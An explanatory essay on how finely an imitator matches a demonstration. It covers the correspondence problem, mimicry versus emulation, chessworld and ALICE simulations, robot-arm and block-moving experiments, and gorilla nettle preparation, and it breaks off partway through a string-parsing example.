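# How Much of a Demonstration an Imitator Copies: From Matching Actions to Reaching Only the Goal

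## What an imitator can be required to match

In imitation, one agent, the imitator, tries to match behaviour it has observed in another, the demonstrator. Either can be a person, an animal, a robot or software. *On the Nature and Evolution of Imitation in the Animal Kingdom* (Whiten and Ham, 1992) reviewed a century of systematic research on imitation. Roboticists have since joined psychologists in studying it, hoping that people could teach a machine a new task by demonstrating it.

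An imitator never copies everything in a demonstration. It may copy each movement, pass through the same stages in its own way, or reach the same result by another method. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, call the fineness of the match its granularity. A finer imitation matches the demonstration at more points, and a coarse one may match it only at the end.

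### A dance and a wall

In *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe a dance instructor who crosses the floor while pupils watch. One pupil copies only the result and walks by any route to the spot where the instructor finished. A second walks along the instructor's path. A third performs the dance steps along that path. Most dance judges would accept only the third performance as a good imitation, even though they wouldn't know what the other two pupils had set out to copy.

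In the second lesson, someone paints a wall. The goal is a covered wall, so the imitator can apply the strokes in any order, use a wider brush, or fetch a ladder that the demonstrator didn't use. An imitator who reproduced the hand movements exactly but stood too far away for the brush to touch the wall would fail. Breazeal and Scassellati (2002), in a review of robots that imitate humans, describe a similar case in which a robot moves its arm along the painter's trajectory and may or may not make contact with a brush or a wall.

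So copying movements in fine detail suits the dance but is useless for painting the wall. Alissandrakis and colleagues point out that paint stains on the floor spoil the job even if the imitator has covered the whole wall, so someone has to decide whether the result to be matched includes the floor.

### The correspondence problem

Pupil and teacher in these examples have much the same body, but "the same movement" is still ambiguous. If the demonstrator faces the imitator and raises her left arm, he can raise his own left arm or mirror her by raising his right. If she unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, he may or may not have to keep the paper intact too. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn use such cases in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* to show that there is more than one way to pair one agent's actions with another's, even when their bodies are similar.

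Pairing body parts is harder when the imitator's body differs from the demonstrator's. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn cite Louis Herman's studies of dolphins that imitated people. When the human waved bent forearms, the dolphin wiggled its pectoral fins, and when the human lifted her legs out of the water, the dolphin lifted its tail. A robot can nod convincingly with fewer neck joints than a person has. A pairing may also be partial, since a robot that copies arm movements needs no rule about legs and may not have legs at all.

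In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's informal version of the correspondence problem, an imitator has seen a demonstrator go from a starting state through a series or hierarchy of subgoals. The imitator must find and perform actions, within the limits of its own body, that lead from a corresponding starting state through corresponding subgoals. A subgoal is any state, action or effect that the imitator has to match, and it need not be consciously intended. A bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient towards food has goals in this sense, because the behaviour benefits it.

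In the formal version, Y is the set of states the demonstrator can be in, and X is the set of states the imitator can be in. A state includes the agent's surroundings as well as its body, so a half-painted wall is part of the painter's state. Each agent also has a set of elementary actions, which it can combine into sequences. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn work with sequences because the imitator may need several actions to match one of the demonstrator's, as when a child needs two steps for an adult's one. They also count sensory events as actions to keep the notation short.

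A correspondence then consists of two relations. The relation Φ (phi) is a list of pairs of states, one from each agent, that count as corresponding. The relation Ψ (psi) is a list of pairs of action sequences that count as corresponding. The two lists have to fit together in the following way:

> Suppose the imitator starts in state x and performs action sequence s, while the demonstrator starts in state y and performs action sequence t. If x corresponds to y and s corresponds to t, then the states they reach must also correspond.

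In short, corresponding actions from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. This explains the case of the painter who stood too far from the wall. He made the right movements, but he was out of reach of the wall, so his state did not correspond to the demonstrator's. The condition therefore does not guarantee that his movements would lead to a corresponding state.

To score an attempt, someone first cuts the demonstration into k consecutive action sequences, t₁ to tₖ. The demonstrator begins in state y₀, arrives in y₁ after t₁, in y₂ after t₂, and so on up to yₖ. The imitator begins in a corresponding state x₀ and performs its own sequences s₁ to sₖ, which take it through the states x₁ to xₖ. Its task is to make this total as small as possible:

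> d((y₁, t₁), (x₁, s₁)) + d((y₂, t₂), (x₂, s₂)) + … + d((yₖ, tₖ), (xₖ, sₖ))

Each term corresponds to one point i of the demonstration, where i runs from 1 to k. The pair (yᵢ, tᵢ) contains the state the demonstrator had reached at that point and the actions that brought it there, and (xᵢ, sᵢ) contains the same for the imitator. The dissimilarity measure d turns the two pairs into a number that is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse.

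The number k is the granularity. When k = 1, the demonstration is a single piece, and t₁ is the demonstrator's entire sequence of actions. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn say that only the overall end result then counts, but t₁ is still in the formula, so this is true only if d also leaves out the actions.

### How many points, and what to compare at each

The formula has two separate settings, so the possible requirements do not lie on a single scale from exact copying to bare results. One setting is k, the number of points at which someone compares the two behaviours. The other is d, the measure that fixes what they compare at each point, which can be based on actions alone or states alone. For goals, the designer or observer first decides which condition the demonstrator was trying to bring about, then picks a d that is zero when the imitator meets that condition and large when it does not.

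An invented example shows how much the two settings can differ. The demonstrator stands in front of a wall with three strips and uses a brush to paint the left strip, then the middle, then the right. For actions, let d be 1 whenever the imitator uses a different tool or reaches in a different direction, and 0 otherwise. For states, let d be the number of strips painted on one of their walls and bare on the other. Four imitators score as follows, with lower totals meaning closer matches.

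| Imitator | Actions, k = 3 | States, k = 3 | States, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush, left to right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roller, left to right | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Brush, right to left | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Same arm movements, out of reach of the wall | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The painter who works from right to left has covered the wrong strip after the first stroke, so two strips differ from the demonstration. Two still differ after the second stroke and none after the third, for a total of 4. At k = 1, only the final results are compared, so the same painter matches perfectly.

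The last row shows why blindly copying actions differs from matching states with a very large k. This imitator has the best possible score for actions and the worst in the table for states. Raising k adds more snapshots of the wall, and he fails all of them. The roller painter would pass every snapshot, even if there were three hundred, without making any of the demonstrator's movements, so adding snapshots never requires an imitator to hold a brush in a particular way.

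Since a state includes the body, the snapshots could show the painter's posture instead of the wall. If they are close enough together, matching them all amounts to matching the movement, at least for an imitator built like the demonstrator. But this requires changing what d compares, and increasing k alone is not enough.

An imitator with a different body may match every state in a demonstration without matching any of the actions. A paint sprayer on a rail, for example, has no arm, so it can't copy the demonstrator's arm movements, but it could cover the strips one by one in the same order and match every state of the wall. Its designer could declare in Ψ that one pass of the nozzle corresponds to one brush stroke. This would pair the two by their effect on the wall, but the movements would still be different.

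### Why a coarser match leaves more options

Suppose now that the imitator must meet its subgoals exactly, and that a coarse list of subgoals is made by removing some items from a fine one. Any behaviour that meets everything on the fine list also meets everything on the coarse list, because every item on the coarse list is also on the fine one. Removing a subgoal may therefore allow new behaviours, but it cannot rule out any that were already allowed.

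On the three-strip wall, an imitator that paints one strip at a time can use only one order if it must match all three states, but any of six if it must match only the final state. On a wall of ten strips, the numbers are one and 3,628,800. Some imitators' bodies prevent them from matching every state. A sprayer whose jet always covers two neighbouring strips cannot produce a wall with only the left strip painted, so it cannot meet the fine list, though it can meet the coarse one in two passes.

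The argument depends on the coarse list being part of the fine one. "Make the same arm movements" does not include "end with a covered wall", since the painter who stood out of reach made the movements but left the wall uncovered. Copying the actions guarantees the result only if the result is also on the list, or if the starting states correspond and the paired actions meet the condition on Φ and Ψ. People who treat action copying as the strictest form of imitation tend to assume that it always includes the result.

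Exactness matters too, because the formula itself requires only the smallest total. If the imitator is allowed a total dissimilarity of up to 5, for instance, the nesting still holds, because no term is negative and dropping terms therefore never raises the sum. But dropping terms may change which behaviour scores best. For example, suppose the dance instructor reaches the mirror by way of a far corner just as the music stops. A pupil with a shorter stride who goes to the corner will not reach the mirror in time. If both the corner and the mirror count, the pupil's best attempt may be a compromise that falls short of the mirror, whereas the best attempt reaches it if only the mirror counts.

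An imitator that has only the finished wall to go by can choose the order in which to paint it, but must find a workable order itself, so having more options doesn't necessarily mean it will do better.

### Names for the kinds of matching

Psychologists had named several kinds of matching before anyone wrote down the formula. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner (1993), in *Cultural Learning*, distinguish three of them using the example of an infant who sees an adult open a jar. The infant is mimicking if it twists the lid as the adult did, but without pressing and without understanding that the goal is to open the jar. It is emulating if it has seen that the jar can open and opens it with methods it already knew. They call it imitative learning only if the infant uses the adult's method in order to open the jar.

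In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's scheme, mimicry is matching under a measure that counts actions but not states or goals, and emulation is matching under one that counts states. Byrne and Russon (1998), in *Learning by imitation*, credit the term "emulation" to Tomasello (1990), who took it from Wood (1989) and contrasted it with "impersonation". Tomasello's emulator reproduces the completed goal "by whatever means it may devise", which Whiten and Ham called goal emulation. Byrne and Russon complain that "emulation" on its own later widened to include learning what a tool can do, which they think may require quite different mental processes.

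Emulation and goal emulation are easiest to tell apart when the demonstrator makes a mistake. If the painter misses a patch, an imitator that matches the actual result leaves the same patch bare, while one that matches the goal paints it. In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, Carpenter and Call describe an experiment of this kind that Andrew Meltzoff ran with 18-month-old children. The children watched an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but the adult's hands kept slipping off the ends. They then pulled it apart as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. They had never seen the result, and the actions they had seen were slips, so Carpenter and Call interpret this as matching what the adult meant to do. Researchers still dispute how much understanding emulation in general requires. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, they first thought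 it required no grasp of the goal, and findings like Meltzoff's made that view harder to maintain.

Simpler processes can look like any of these. In stimulus enhancement, seeing another animal at work draws the observer's attention to a place or an object, and the observer learns the rest by trial and error. Byrne and Russon's example is a monkey that sees another eating under a coconut tree, starts to handle the nuts, and happens on the same way of cracking them. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn classify this as state matching at low granularity, since their scheme covers only the match, not the process that produced it.

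Byrne and Russon proposed program-level imitation for the great apes, partly on the evidence of how mountain gorillas prepare nettles. They distinguish it from action-level imitation, in which an ape copies a detailed, linear series of acts. In program-level imitation, the ape copies the layout of the task, meaning its stages, their order and which stages are nested inside others, but can use different detailed movements. An imitator copying a decorator at the program level might mask the edges, fill in the large areas, go over any thin patches until none remain, and clean up, but could hold the brush differently from the decorator.

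The step "until none remain" is a problem for the formula as it stands. One painter may need two rounds and another five, so the fourth action of one no longer corresponds to the fourth action of the other. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's informal statement allows for a hierarchy of subgoals, and they place program-level imitation among matches of tasks with loops and conditions, but their formal statement has only a plain sequence. To apply it here, we have to count finished stages and let each stage contain as many strokes as it needs.

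Byrne and Russon's article appeared with commentaries, some of which criticized its categories. *When actions are carved at the joints* (1998) accepts that goals drive imitation, but holds that tasks with several goals, and not only tasks with several stages, reveal program-level copying. This is again the difference between the number and the kind of subgoals, since a task can have many stages that all serve a single goal. *A Piagetian view of imitation* (1998) draws on Jean Piaget's studies of infants to argue that there are intermediate steps between the action level and the program level. *How imitators represent the imitated* warns that treating program-level imitation as one absolute category may mislead. The formula supports these last two commentaries, because neither k nor d has a natural break where one level would end and the other begin.

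*Three sources of information in social learning* (Call and Carpenter, 2002) instead classifies behaviour by what the imitator takes from the demonstration: the action, the result or the goal. Each is either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. *Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the full classification.

| Goal adopted | Action copied | Result reproduced | Name |
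|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Imitation |
| Yes | Yes | No | Failed imitation |
| Yes | No | Yes | Goal emulation |
| Yes | No | No | Goal emulation |
| No | Yes | Yes | Mimicry |
| No | Yes | No | Mimicry |
| No | No | Yes | Emulation |
| No | No | No | Other |

The table classifies imitators by the kind of match and has no column for k, so an imitator that reproduces one final result and one that reproduces twenty intermediate results both count as emulators. The table also doesn't separate the levels that Carpenter and Call recognize within each element. "Action" can mean the general movement, its style, the hand used or the exact position of the fingers. They later added a fourth element, context. For example, if the lid of the imitator's box is stuck, a perfect copy of the action will not open it, and if the food at the end of a rake is rotten, an observer may conclude that the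 demonstrator wants the rake for something else.

The first column poses a more practical difficulty, because an experimenter can film actions and results but has to infer goals. Imitation and mimicry (the first and fifth rows) involve the same visible behaviour, as do goal emulation and emulation (the third and seventh).

### Who decides what matches

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn acknowledge that, in their own framework, whether one behaviour matches another is "very much a subjective issue", because it depends on the pairing and the measure an observer has adopted. The observer may be the demonstrator, the imitator or a third party, and they may disagree. They imagine a bird that learns to produce an ultrasonic call from hearing a dog whistle. A person nearby hears nothing and cannot say whether the call resembles the whistle, but someone with equipment that shifts the sound into the human range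 can tell. They add that the framework describes a match from the outside, and they do not claim that any animal makes such a calculation.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn suggest building rival models of an animal, each with its own dissimilarity measure, and checking which model best predicts what the animal does. This works only if the models make different predictions. The painter in the first row of the strip example, who repeats the demonstrator's strokes in the same order, scores zero in every column, so watching her doesn't show which measure she cares about. An experimenter would learn more by leaving a roller next to the brush and seeing which one she picks up.

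## Chess pieces that imitate a queen

In a computer simulation of imitation, the programmer sets the imitator's subgoals and dissimilarity measure, which someone watching a person or an animal has to guess. Alissandrakis and colleagues built such a simulation, called chessworld, in 2000. One chess piece, usually a queen, moves around an otherwise empty board, and another piece then starts from the same square and tries to imitate it.

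In chessworld, Alissandrakis and colleagues use chess pieces to represent different bodies, because each kind of piece has its own rules of movement. A rook slides any number of squares along a row or column, and a bishop slides any number of squares diagonally. A queen can do both. A king moves one square in any direction, and a knight jumps two squares in one direction and one square to the side. The researchers left out the pawn because it can't move backwards. Chessworld has no chess games or captures, and the only obstacles are the edges of the board.

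A bishop never leaves the colour of its starting square, so it cannot reach half the board, however well it chooses its moves. A knight can reach any square, but it needs at least three moves to get to the next square in its row. Since these limits are easy to check, we can tell whether an imitator failed because of the moves available to it or because of how it chose among them.

Chessworld leaves out the problem of perception. The imitator receives the queen's whole path without errors, and the program has already divided it into subgoals.

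### One walk, three lists of subgoals

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, define three granularities:

- At end-point level, the only subgoal is the square where the whole walk finishes.
- At trajectory level, the subgoals are the squares where each of the queen's moves finishes.
- At path level, the subgoals also include every square that the queen slides across.

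If the queen slides three squares east and then three squares north, the end-point list contains one square, the trajectory list two and the path list six. Alissandrakis and colleagues compare the end-point level to emulation, the trajectory level to program-level imitation and the path level to action-level imitation.

The last comparison is loose, because even the path-level list contains only states. A second queen imitating the first at path level has to land on all six squares, so it takes six short steps where the first made two long slides. At trajectory level, it would make the same two slides. Path-level imitation therefore matches more of the demonstrator's states but fewer of its actions.

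### How the imitator chooses its moves

The imitator needs a measure of how far it is from a subgoal. Chessworld offers three, each of which gives the distance between a square (x₁, y₁) and a square (x₂, y₂):

- The Hamming norm, better known as Manhattan distance, adds the horizontal and vertical differences: |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|.
- Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the squares: √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).
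- The infinity norm takes whichever of the two differences is larger: max(|x₁ − x₂|, |y₁ − y₂|). This is also the number of moves a king would need.

For a subgoal three squares east and one square north, the distances are 4, about 3.16, and 3.

The imitator then follows a greedy algorithm, meaning one that always takes the step that looks best at the moment:

1. Take the next subgoal on the list.
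2. For every move the piece can make, work out how far from the subgoal it would land.
3. Make the move that leaves the smallest distance, as long as this is less than the present distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the piece reaches the subgoal or no single move brings it closer.
5. Go on to the next subgoal from wherever the piece now stands.

The distance left over at each subgoal is one term of the general sum that an imitator must minimize. The greedy algorithm reduces these terms one at a time and in order, so it never accepts a poor result at one subgoal to do better at the next. It also cannot move temporarily further from a subgoal to reach it later.

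### A bishop on a short walk

This invented example uses a shorter walk than the published experiments. The queen starts at (0,0), in the bottom left corner of the board, and goes to (3,0) and then to (3,3). A bishop imitates it using Euclidean distance. The bishop can stand only on squares whose coordinates add up to an even number.

At end-point level, the only subgoal is (3,3). The bishop slides there along the diagonal in one move.

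At trajectory level, the first subgoal is (3,0), which the bishop cannot reach because the square is the wrong colour. The bishop starts at a distance of 3. Its best moves are to (1,1) and (2,2), which both leave a distance of about 2.24. If it moves to (1,1), its next move is to (2,0), at a distance of 1. No move from (2,0) brings it closer, so its target becomes the next subgoal, (3,3), now about 3.16 away. Its best move is to (4,2), at a distance of about 1.41, and it then moves to (3,3). It has made four moves and met one of its two subgoals. If it had begun with (2,2), it would also have needed four moves and met only the last subgoal.

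At path level there are six subgoals, and the colour of the squares blocks every other one.

| Subgoal | Bishop stands at | What it does | Subgoal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,0) | Stays, since no move lands closer than 1 | No |
| (2,0) | (0,0) | Moves to (1,1), then to (2,0) | Yes |
| (3,0) | (2,0) | Stays, since no move lands closer than 1 | No |
| (3,1) | (2,0) | Moves to (3,1) | Yes |
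| (3,2) | (3,1) | Stays, since no move lands closer than 1 | No |
| (3,3) | (3,1) | Moves to (2,2) or (4,2), then to (3,3) | Yes |

The bishop reaches the final square at all three levels, but its scores differ.

| Granularity | Moves | Subgoals met | Sum of distances left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| End point | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Trajectory | 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| Path | 5 | 3 of 6 | 3 |

As the granularity gets finer, the bishop's total in the last column rises (a worse score) because the longer list includes more squares it can't reach. At path level, the bishop lands on every square of the queen's walk that a bishop of its colour can reach, while at trajectory level it lands on at most two of those squares. So scores at different granularities can't be compared directly.

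### Body, measure and granularity together

In the published example, Alissandrakis and colleagues had the queen make three straight moves. A bishop imitating it at path level, with Euclidean distance, landed in order on every square of the queen's path that was its own colour. It could not finish where the queen did because the last square was the other colour. A knight at trajectory level, with the Hamming norm, met only one of three subgoals and missed the final square, but it came within one square of each and its route had roughly the shape of the queen's. A rook followed the queen's route at trajectory level but left out parts of it at end-point level.

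They also changed the distance measure while keeping the granularity fixed. At trajectory level, a king using the Hamming norm stayed close to the queen's route. With the infinity norm it strayed to the side, though it still met every subgoal. If the subgoal is three squares east, a step east and a step north-east both reduce the infinity norm from 3 to 2, so that norm doesn't favour the straight step. The Hamming norm does, because it falls to 2 after a step east but stays at 3 after a step north-east. Trajectory-level subgoals don't specify the squares in between, so in this case the distance measure determines the king's route from one subgoal to the next.

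In some combinations, the imitator gets stuck before reaching its subgoal because no single move would bring it closer. Alissandrakis and colleagues listed every position in which this happens. Kings and queens never get stuck. The other pieces get stuck when the subgoal lies as follows:

| Imitator | Hamming norm | Euclidean distance | Infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Never | Never | Anywhere on a diagonal |
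| Bishop | Anywhere in the same row or column | Next square in the row or column | Next square in the row or column |
| Knight | Next square in the row or column | Next square in the row or column | Any neighbouring square |

The original swaps the bishop's entries for the Hamming norm and the infinity norm, apparently by mistake. If the subgoal is two squares east of the bishop, one diagonal step leaves the bishop one square short and one square to the side. The Hamming norm is still 2, but the infinity norm has fallen from 2 to 1.

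Because of these dead ends, a change of granularity can help one imitator and hurt another. Suppose a rook imitates the invented walk using the infinity norm. At end-point level, the subgoal (3,3) lies on a diagonal from the rook's starting square, so the rook never moves. At trajectory level, it slides to (3,0) and then to (3,3), meeting both subgoals, because the extra subgoal directs it to a square that its search would otherwise miss.

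A bishop with the Hamming norm shows the opposite. At end-point level, it reaches (3,3) in one move. At path level, it cannot get closer to any of the first three subgoals, so it is still at (0,0) when it turns to (3,1). Three moves are then equally good. If it chooses (2,2), it goes on to (3,1), two squares straight from the final subgoal at (3,3). No diagonal move from there reduces the Hamming norm, so the bishop stops at (3,1).

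The shorter list did not itself rule out any routes. The rook was also allowed to go through (3,0) at the end-point level, but its algorithm could not find that route because the first move would not have brought the rook closer to (3,3).

### A library of matching moves

The greedy algorithm also has no memory. If the queen makes the same move a hundred times, the imitator recomputes its response and makes the same mistake each time. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn added a memory in *Through the Looking-Glass with ALICE*. ALICE stands for Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondences between Embodiments.

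They illustrate the problem with a queen that moves three squares east. They score each imitator by the share of the original distance to the target that it covers. A rook or another queen copies the move directly and a king takes three steps, so all three score 100%. A bishop stops one square from the target and scores 67%. The knight jumps two squares east and one to the side, and scores 53%. A knight could reach the target by jumping one square west and two north, and then twice jumping two squares east and one south. The greedy algorithm never finds this route because the first jump increases the knight's distance from the target from 3 to about 4.5.

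ALICE adds two things to the algorithm. The first is a library in which the imitator stores its answer to each demonstrator move it encounters. When the same move comes up again, the imitator reuses the stored answer, which saves work but does not improve the answers.

The second is a search through the imitator's own history. In the 2002 experiments, the program calculated the overall displacement of every run of two to four moves that the imitator had made. If this exactly equalled the displacement of a demonstrator move already in the library, the program stored the run as another way to match that move. A run can begin while the imitator is pursuing one subgoal and end while it is pursuing another. Its jumps may therefore add up to a displacement that the greedy algorithm could never have produced for a single subgoal, even though each jump brought the knight closer to its subgoal at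 the time. ALICE doesn't plan these routes and can store one only after the imitator has happened to make it.

To test this, Alissandrakis and colleagues generated 3,000 random queen moves and split them into 300 sequences of ten. The imitators worked at trajectory level with the Hamming norm. One score measured how much of the distance to each subgoal an imitator covered, and the other measured the share of subgoals it met exactly. They averaged the knight's results over ten runs.

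| Imitator | Greedy algorithm alone | With ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| King and rook | Perfect on both scores | No room to improve |
| Knight | Under 80% of the distance, under 20% of the subgoals | Nearly perfect on both scores in the end |
| Bishop | Limited by the colour of the squares | No significant change |

Without ALICE, the knight did not improve over the 300 sequences. With ALICE, its advantage became statistically significant after about 75 sequences and remained so. The knight's score without ALICE also depends heavily on the measure. Because it usually lands near its subgoal, it scores fairly well by distance but very poorly by exact hits.

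The knight sometimes failed even after it had learned a match for every move, because the library records displacements but not where on the board the knight stood. A route that works in the middle may run off the board near an edge. Alissandrakis and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the same walk in the centre of a 100-by-100 board, where the knight's success rate stayed at 100% once the library had enough exact matches.

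They say the bishop made no progress because the greedy algorithm already brings it as close as its body allows. This is true for Euclidean distance but hard to reconcile with the Hamming norm they report using. With that norm, the greedy algorithm should leave the bishop where it is even when the queen moves two squares east, which the bishop could match exactly in two moves, so ALICE should have been able to improve the bishop's imitation.

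Granularity also matters when interpreting the perfect scores of the king and rook. A rook replaces each of the queen's diagonal slides with one horizontal and one vertical move, which counts as a perfect match at trajectory level. Path-level subgoals would include the squares on the diagonal, so the rook would have to alternate horizontal and vertical moves of one square each to reach them all.

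### Arms with different numbers of joints

Unlike chess pieces, robot arms have a posture as well as a position. In *Do as I Do*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn applied ALICE to simulated robot arms that turn on a flat surface. The imitator tried to keep the tip of its arm where the demonstrator's tip was, so the two arms could have different numbers of joints. When the demonstrator had three joints, imitators with three and four joints did about equally well, and one with two joints did somewhat worse.

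In the demonstration, the arm curled up anticlockwise. When the imitator had to match only the final position of the tip, it put the tip in the right place by folding all its joints clockwise, which its designers had not expected. Neither the measure nor the single subgoal required the arm to bend the same way as in the demonstration.

*Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, describes a later version with separate measures for the arm's posture, the change in its joint angles and the line of paint left by its tip. Comparing postures requires deciding which joints correspond. If one arm has twice as many joints as the other, the measure uses only every second one of its joints.

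### Moving objects on a table

The line of paint is an effect on the surroundings, and such effects are often what matter to a person who wants help from a robot. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues describe JABBERWOCKY, a system that deals only with such effects. A person arranges three coloured blocks on a square surface 50 cm wide, and motion sensors record where each block is and which way it points. The system ignores the person's arm movements and posture.

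It turns the recording into subgoals by looking for critical points, where a block changes direction or orientation by more than a set threshold. A higher threshold would produce fewer subgoals. One published demonstration yielded 6 critical points and another 23.

For each subgoal, the designer must then define what counts as "the same" place for a block. JABBERWOCKY offers three main definitions. Under relative displacement, the imitator moves its block as far as the demonstrator did and in the same direction. Under absolute position, it moves the block to the same spot on the surface. Under relative position, it places the block so that the triangle formed by the three blocks has the same angles as in the demonstration, though its size may differ.

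An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Positions are in centimetres from the bottom left corner. The demonstrator slides a red block 10 cm to the right, from (10,10) to (20,10). The other two blocks are at (20,20) and (30,20), so the red block finishes 10 cm directly below the first, and those two are also 10 cm apart. On the imitator's table, the red block starts at (25,10) and the others are at (10,40) and (30,40).

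| What the imitator matches | Where its red block finishes | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | (35,10) | 10 cm right |
| Absolute position | (20,10) | 5 cm left |
| Relative position | (10,20) | 15 cm left and 10 cm up |

The imitator meets the single subgoal in each row exactly, but the block finishes in three different places. The same ambiguity arises with rotation. If the demonstrator turns a block from 0° to 90° and the imitator's block starts at 30°, the imitator can match the 90° turn and finish at 120°, or match the final orientation and stop at 90°. "Copy only the result" is therefore an incomplete instruction, even at the coarsest granularity.

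If both tables start with the same layout and the blocks move in the same order, all these measures lead to the same behaviour. An observer would have to change the starting layout to tell which measure an imitator was using.

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues (2005), in *An Approach for Programming Robots by Demonstration*, used a single human demonstration and four new layouts, three of which they made by rotating the arrangement of blocks by 45°, 90° or 180°. When a simulated arm matched relative position, the blocks kept their arrangement, and their tracks changed with the layout. When it matched relative displacement, the aim was to move each block along its original track from a new starting point. In three of the four layouts, a block ran into another block or the edge of the surface. The system, JABBERWOCKY, doesn't look for a way around an obstacle, so it moved the block as far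 as it could and then went on with the task.

The imitator's body again limits the choice of measure. Alissandrakis and colleagues also replaced the three blocks with three small simulated robots on wheels, each driving along the path of one block. These robots could reach the right positions, but they had to point in the direction they were driving, so the measure left out orientation. In the same test, the researchers used a different measure for each block, which shows that a single task can combine several meanings of "the same result".

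The design of JABBERWOCKY includes a module that would work out from the demonstration which measures and subgoals to use. In these experiments, Alissandrakis and colleagues chose them by hand, as they had in chessworld. They suggested that repeated demonstrations, or gestures such as pointing, might help a robot work out what matters. Other researchers have built robots that select their own subgoals. Alissandrakis and colleagues added that an imitator may have to change its measure and granularity partway through a task. For example, a robot laying a table might have to put the plates at fixed places and then position each fork relative to its plate.

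## Gorillas preparing nettles: copying the stages of a task

In chessworld, the imitator starts with a finished list of subgoals. Byrne and Russon argue that young mountain gorillas build such a list by watching their mothers prepare stinging nettles, and they think the infants work out the finger movements by trial and error. Nettle preparation is their main example of program-level imitation.

These gorillas live on the volcanoes of Rwanda and its neighbours, where almost no fleshy fruit grows. They eat leaves and stems instead, including those of the nettle *Laportea alatipes*. Its worst stings are on the main stem and the leaf stalks. There are more along the edges of the leaves, and fewer on the undersides. A gorilla prepares a handful in stages:

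1. It pulls the plant within reach.
2. It closes one hand loosely around the base of the stem and slides the hand upwards, stripping off the leaves. It may do this several times, holding the leaves it already has with its lower fingers.
3. It grips the leaf blades in one hand, twists off the stalks with the other and drops them. If the handful is still small, it goes back for more leaves.
4. It picks out any dead leaves or other debris.
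5. It pulls the leaves partly out of its fist and folds them over its thumb, so that only the undersides face outwards.
6. It puts the parcel into its mouth without touching its lips.

Byrne and Russon write this as a set of nested rules, like a grammar, with optional parts in brackets:

- prepare nettles = find + collect + (clean) + fold
- collect = strip + tear off stalks + (collect again)
- strip = strip once + (strip again)

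Byrne and Russon infer this structure from the loops and the optional step, which a fixed chain of movements could not produce. They also point out that gorillas clean debris from nettles the same way they clean it from bedstraw, a climbing plant covered in tiny hooks. After cleaning bedstraw, a gorilla rolls the bundle against its chin or palate and slices it with its back teeth. If each movement simply triggered the next, a gorilla that had just cleaned nettles might sometimes roll them against its chin by mistake, but they report that this never happens. However, the sight of the plant alone might be enough to prevent the mistake.

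### Shared stages and individual grips

The case for copying rests on a difference between levels of detail.

| Level of detail | What observers found | Byrne and Russon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grips and finger movements | Each gorilla had its own preferred set, and all worked equally well | Trial and error |
| Which hand does which job | Each gorilla had strong preferences, unrelated to those of its mother or the leading male | No copying |
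| Stages and their order | Essentially the same in every gorilla | Copying |

An infant's likely models are its mother and the leading male, because other adults don't tolerate an infant close by while they feed, and a few metres of dense vegetation can hide them from view. If infants copied which hand to use, hand preferences should therefore run in families. Infants learn quickly, and by about age three they prepare a handful as fast as an adult. Byrne (1999) reports in *Imitation without intentionality* that no infant took a partly prepared plant from its mother in 510 hours of observation, which rules out one way an infant could learn the stages without watching them being done.

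Byrne and Russon then find it implausible that the plant's constraints would lead every self-taught gorilla to the same sequence of stages but not to the same finger movements. The technique has between six and ten component processes, which a gorilla could combine in many ways. It could even pick off the leaves one at a time and eat each blade while holding the stalk, which is slow but works.

Vereijken and Whiting (1998), in *Hoist by their own petard*, reply that we should expect this, because the properties of the plant and of the gorilla's body restrict the overall plan more than the details. For example, a gorilla has to get leaves off the stem before it can fold them, but it can hold them with any of several grips. Self-taught gorillas would then share their stages and differ in their grips, as the wild ones do. Byrne and Russon acknowledge that it would help to find two equally good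 techniques and see whether they ran in families, but they think this is unlikely to occur in nature.

### How an observer could find the stages

Byrne's 1999 article proposes a mechanism called string parsing. The observer divides what it sees into a string of elements, remembers many such strings and compares them. Regularities across the strings reveal how the task is organized, even if the observer doesn't understand what the demonstrator intends or why each step works.

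In an invented example, an infant watches its mother prepare six handfuls of nettles. She pulls the plant in (P), strips leaves (S), tears off stalks (T), cleans out debris (C), folds (F) and eats (E). She also scratches her nose once (N), and a noise interrupts her twice (\*).

| Handful | What the infant sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | P S T F E |
| 2 | P S S T C F E |
| 3 | P S T S T C F E |
| 4 | P S N S T F E |
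| 5 | P S T \* F E |
| 6 | P S \* S T F E |

By comparing the strings, the infant could extract the following:

- **The end of the task:** every string finishes with E, and eating is easy to recognize.
- **Necessary steps:** P, S, T, F and E appear in every string and first appear in the same order. N appears only once, so the infant can ignore it.
- **An optional step:** C is sometimes missing, but when it occurs it always comes just before F.
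- **Loops:** S repeats in the second string, and the pair S T repeats in the third. One loop therefore lies inside another.
- **Joints between units:** after the interruption in the fifth string, the mother goes straight on to F, which suggests a break between T and F. In the sixth, she strips again before going on to T, which suggests that S and T belong together. This last clue is weak because she sometimes repeats S anyway, so the infant would need to see more interruptions.

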